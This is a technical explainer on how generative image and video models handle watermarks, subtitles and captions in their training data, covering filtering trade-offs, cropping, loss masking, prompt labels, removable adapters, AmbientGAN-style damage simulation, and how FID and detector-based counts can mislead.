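Suppose that 80,000 pictures in a collection of 1,000,000 have watermarks. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 920,000 clean pictures. Removing every flagged picture discards 46,000 clean ones and leaves 882,000 pictures, of which 8,000, or 0.9%, still have watermarks.

The developer can change the balance by making the detector more or less strict. The rates in this table are invented, and the middle row is the example above.

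| Setting | Watermarks caught | Clean pictures flagged | Watermarked pictures left | Clean pictures lost | Watermarked share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70% | 1% | 24,000 | 9,200 | 2.6% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 8,000 | 46,000 | 0.9% |
| Strict | 98% | 20% | 1,600 | 184,000 | 0.2% |

Going from the middle setting to the strict one removes another 6,400 watermarked pictures but also removes 138,000 clean ones, about 22 for each watermarked picture. When watermarks are rarer, clean pictures make up a larger share of what the filter deletes. If only 1% of the pictures had watermarks, the middle setting would discard 9,000 watermarked pictures and 49,500 clean ones, so 85% of the deleted pictures would be clean.

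A random loss of 5% of the clean pictures would matter little, but the detector probably makes more mistakes on pictures that resemble watermarked ones. If 20,000 of the clean pictures show shop signs and the detector flags half of them, shop signs fall from 2% of the collection to 1.1%, and the finished generator may draw them less often.

Correct deletions also reduce variety. If half of the news photographs have an agency's banner, a perfect watermark detector deletes half of them. Removing captioned cat pictures from LSUN would presumably remove many pictures of Grumpy Cat.

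The 8,000 pictures that the detector misses aren't a random sample. They might mostly have faint watermarks, or lettering in an alphabet that was rare in the detector's training data. An ideal unconditional generator would still put watermarks on 0.9% of its pictures, mostly of the kind that the detector tends to miss.

### Cropping and masking

Many unwanted marks cover only a small part of the picture, so some developers remove the mark and keep the rest. *SkyReels-V2* (2025) describes a model trained mostly on films and television series, where subtitles and channel logos are common. The developers used text detection to find subtitles and a vision-language model to look for logos in the four corners, then cropped the clips to exclude both.

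*MoGA* (2025) describes a similar step, which finds the largest crop that excludes watermarks and subtitles and keeps the original proportions. If a subtitle occupies the bottom 15% of the frame, the crop has to be 15% narrower as well, so it keeps only about 72% of the picture. The developers discard a clip if too little of the picture is left. Cropping changes the composition, and a model trained on many cropped clips may learn to frame people with their feet outside the picture.

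A watermark across the middle is much harder to crop out. For Seedream 3.0, ByteDance left such marks in the pictures but excluded them from the training error. It trained a detector on 15,000 pictures that people had annotated by hand, and the detector draws a box around each flaw. If the boxes cover less than 20% of the picture, training uses the picture but ignores the errors inside them. In simplified form:

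training error = Σ (1 − mᵢ) × (model's estimateᵢ − correct valueᵢ)²

Here i indexes the positions in the compressed picture the model works with, and mᵢ is 1 inside a box and 0 elsewhere. Training does not reward the model for drawing the watermark correctly, but the model still learns from the surrounding scene.

This increased ByteDance's usable data by 21.7%. If that percentage is relative to the 65% that the old filter kept, the method recovered about 40% of the rejected pictures.

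The boxes need to cover each mark completely, because any part left outside still counts in training. The model also has to learn from other pictures what belongs in the masked area. If every clip from one broadcaster has a logo in the same corner, masking removes all the examples of how that corner should look in the broadcaster's programmes. The network also still receives the watermark as part of the noisy picture, so it could learn to use the mark as a clue to the rest of the scene.

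### Labelling marked pictures

Developers can also keep the whole picture and add the missing information to its description. In *AnyText2*, Tuo, Geng and Bo (2024) did this for a program that improves the lettering in Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures. They trained it on AnyWord-3M, a collection of 3.53 million pictures containing text, such as posters, book covers and street scenes, so a filter that deleted pictures with text would have deleted the whole collection. But 25% of the Chinese data and 8% of the English data had unwanted watermarks.

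The collection includes the estimated probability that each picture has a watermark. The researchers added "no watermarks" to the descriptions of pictures with an estimate below 0.5 and "with watermarks" to the rest. Users who want a picture without a watermark include "no watermarks" in their prompt.

A watermarked poster can still teach the model a lot about letters, fonts and layout. Without labels, the model learns a mixture of watermarked and clean pictures:

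p(picture) = (1 − ε) × p(picture | clean) + ε × p(picture | watermarked)

where ε is the watermarked share. With labels, it can learn the two parts separately and draw from only the first. Most of what it learns applies to both, because the same weights produce both kinds of picture.

The imperfect detector from the earlier example would label 882,000 pictures "no watermarks", and 0.9% of those labels would be wrong. Filtering would leave the same share of pictures with undetected watermarks, but labelling keeps every picture. Of the 118,000 pictures labelled "with watermarks", 61% would really have one.

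The difference between the two groups also makes negative prompts more useful. The simplified guidance formula used earlier suggests that, at a strength of 2, using "no watermarks" as the prompt and "with watermarks" as the negative prompt would leave a watermark on only about one picture in 19,000.

The program's predecessor, AnyText, used the watermarked pictures for most of its training and dropped about half a million of them for the last two passes through the data. This method also lets the model learn from those pictures, but it relies on the final passes to stop the model from drawing watermarks. Tuo and colleagues compared how often watermarks appeared in the two programs' pictures.

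| | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Training data with watermarks | 25% | 8% |
| AnyText's pictures with watermarks | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| AnyText2's pictures with watermarks | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Both programs draw watermarks far less often than they appear in the data, but the comparison between the programs is inconclusive. If each percentage comes from 1,000 pictures, a difference as large as the one for Chinese would arise by chance about one time in ten, and the English percentages represent only four and seven pictures. The programs also differ in their design and in the length of their training descriptions. Negative prompts may also have contributed, since the example pictures in *AnyText* (2023) used one that included the word "watermark".

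Labels work only for flaws that somebody has thought to look for. The model can also still draw watermarks, so one may appear if the user forgets the label and the software doesn't add it automatically. If every training picture of a subject has a watermark, the model has to draw that subject without one, though it has never seen an example.

The idea applies to wanted properties too. *Open-Sora 2.0* and *Goku* add a score for the amount of motion to each clip's description, so a model can learn from both slow and fast clips and users can choose which kind to generate.

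### An adapter that developers can remove

AnimateDiff, a 2023 program that adds motion to existing text-to-image models, separates out watermarks in a different way. Its developers trained it on WebVid, the collection of watermarked Shutterstock clips, and wanted it to learn movement from the clips without learning the watermark.

1. They freeze the text-to-image model and add a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. They train the adapter on single frames from the clips, so that it learns how these frames differ from the model's usual pictures, including the watermark.
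2. They leave the trained adapter in place and train new layers on moving clips. Because the adapter already accounts for the watermark, the motion layers gain little by learning it again.
3. To generate a video, they switch the adapter off and keep the motion layers.

In a layer with weights W and input z, the adapter changes the output from Wz to Wz + αABz. The matrices A and B are small, and α is 1 during training and 0 when the adapter is off.

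This avoids having to find the watermark in each frame, but the separation may be incomplete. A watermark stays still while the scene behind it moves. An adapter trained on single frames can't learn that, so the motion layers might learn it instead. The adapter will also learn anything else that distinguishes the frames, such as their lighting, and some of that may be worth keeping.

Developers can also change a network after ordinary training, as with the rank-one edit that removed text from generated churches, but someone has to notice the unwanted text first.

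### Simulating the damage

A developer who knows how the training pictures were damaged can apply the same damage to the generated pictures. Bora and colleagues introduced this method, AmbientGAN, in 2018. *Reproducing AmbientGAN* (Ahmadi, Abdelnaim and colleagues, 2018) explains that the discriminator compares real damaged pictures with generated ones to which simulated damage has been added.

1. The generator makes a picture f.
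2. A program applies the damage, for example g = Hf + n, where H is a fixed operation such as blurring and n is random noise.
3. The discriminator scores g against the real training pictures, which have the same kind of damage.
4. The training algorithm works backwards through the simulated damage and adjusts the generator.

After training, the developer removes the second step and uses f directly. A generator that drew blurred pictures would do worse in training, because the program would blur them again.

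Bora and colleagues proved that the generator can recover the clean distribution exactly under certain conditions. *Advancing the AmbientGAN for learning stochastic object models* (2021) explains that the adversarial training must reach its optimum, and that only one distribution of clean pictures may be consistent with the damaged ones. If a black bar always hides the bottom fifth of the picture, the second condition fails, because the generator could draw anything there without affecting its score. If the bar's position varies, each area is visible in some pictures, so the discriminator can learn much more about what belongs there.

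The developer also has to know how the images were damaged. *Ambient Hidden Space of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes a setting where the distribution of clean images is unknown but the distribution of the damage is known. Medical imaging, the subject of *Progressively-Growing AmbientGANs For Learning Stochastic Object Models From Imaging Measurements* (2020), fits this setting because engineers can describe mathematically how a scanner turns an object into noisy measurements. JPEG compression is also easy to simulate with ordinary software, though web pictures may have been compressed several times at unknown settings.

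Meme captions are harder to handle because the program has to match both how often they appear and how they look. Suppose 5% of the training cats have captions and the program pastes realistic captions onto a random 5% of the generated ones. If the generator also drew captions on 5% of its cats, about 9.8% would reach the discriminator with at least one, so the generator does better by drawing none. But if the program adds captions to only 2%, the generator does best by drawing them on about 3.1% itself, which brings the total to 5%. Training also pushes the generator to draw captions if the simulated ones use the wrong font or wording, because the discriminator can tell them from real ones.

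Diffusion models have no discriminator, so they need another method. Ambient Diffusion, introduced by Daras and colleagues in 2023, trains a network on pictures with missing pixels. During training, the program hides some of the surviving pixels as well, and the network has to fill in the whole picture. The program then checks the result against all the pixels that survived in the original, including the ones it hid. Nothing in the input distinguishes the new gaps from the old ones, so the network has to learn to fill them all. The researchers found that this could work even with 90% of the pixels missing. In principle, a developer could treat detected captions as missing pixels.

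A 2025 version, Ambient Diffusion Omni, doesn't need an exact description of the damage. It uses poor pictures mainly when training the network on very noisy images. With enough noise, a blurred cat and a sharp cat look almost the same, so the network can learn broad shapes from the blurred one without learning the blur. Large white letters stay visible through more noise than fine compression damage, so captioned pictures would presumably be useful for a smaller part of training.

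### Why FID can reward captions

FID can make a successful clean-up look like a failure if the reference set, the real pictures used for comparison, still contains captions.

A simplified version with a single feature shows the effect. Let the feature be 1 for a picture with a caption and 0 for one without, and let q be the share of generated pictures with captions. For one feature, FID's formula becomes:

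d² = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

The average is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). The table compares generators with two reference sets, one with captions on 5% of its pictures and one with none.

| Generated pictures with captions | d² from the uncleaned set | d² from the cleaned set |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.050 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.050 |
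| 10% | 0.009 | 0.100 |

A lower score is better, so the generator with no captions ranks last when scored against the uncleaned set, even behind one that draws twice as many captions as the data contains. Scoring against the cleaned set reverses the ranking. Most of the many features real FID uses have little to do with captions, so the effect on it may be small. But the effect does occur with other kinds of damage. For example, compressing the church images StyleGAN2 generated improved their FID.

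Cleaning the reference set can also hide the filter's mistakes. If the filter wrongly removed most shop signs from the training pictures and the developer uses it on the reference set too, the loss won't affect the FID score. It makes sense to report FID against both the cleaned and uncleaned reference sets, along with a direct count of the unwanted content.

### Counting what remains

The developer should count how many generated pictures have lettering that nobody asked for. They should decide in advance what qualifies, since they might count a smear that resembles a signature but not a sign above a shop. The pictures should come from random inputs, without truncation, or from a random sample of ordinary prompts that don't request text.

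In the church generator described earlier, researchers counted 64 pictures with text in the middle out of 1,000. For a share p in a sample of n independent pictures, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.064 × 0.936/1,000) = 0.0077

The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 1.5 percentage points, so the generator's true rate at that setting is probably between 4.9% and 7.9%. A sample of 1,000 pictures is enough to show a fall from 6.4% to 1%, but reliably distinguishing 0.9% from 0.5% would take about 7,000 pictures from each model. The margin is wider if the pictures come from only a few prompts, because pictures from the same prompt tend to have the same flaws.

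Counting thousands of pictures by eye is tedious, but an automatic detector can be very misleading when the flaw is rare. Take the detector that catches 90% of watermarks and wrongly flags 5% of clean pictures. If 0.9% of a generator's pictures have watermarks, it flags about 5.8% of them, most of them wrongly. The developer can correct for this if both error rates are known:

true share = (flagged share − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05)

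These error rates have to be measured on generated pictures that people have checked, because a detector that works well on real watermarks may miss the garbled ones in generated pictures, especially if it relies on readable words.

The detector that counts watermarks in the generated images should be different from the one that filtered the training data. If a detector misses faint watermarks, they stay in the training images, the generator learns to draw them, and the same detector misses them again in the output. The count would then be close to zero even though the watermarks were still there.

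A person can catch some of these mistakes. *MFVSR* (2026), a test for software that removes subtitles, needed 3,000 videos without subtitles. Text recognition screened the videos first, then people checked the remaining ones for subtitles and obvious watermarks. Small logos could stay if they were fixed in a corner and couldn't be mistaken for subtitles. Those logos didn't interfere with a test of subtitle removal, but a developer training a video generator would probably want them removed.
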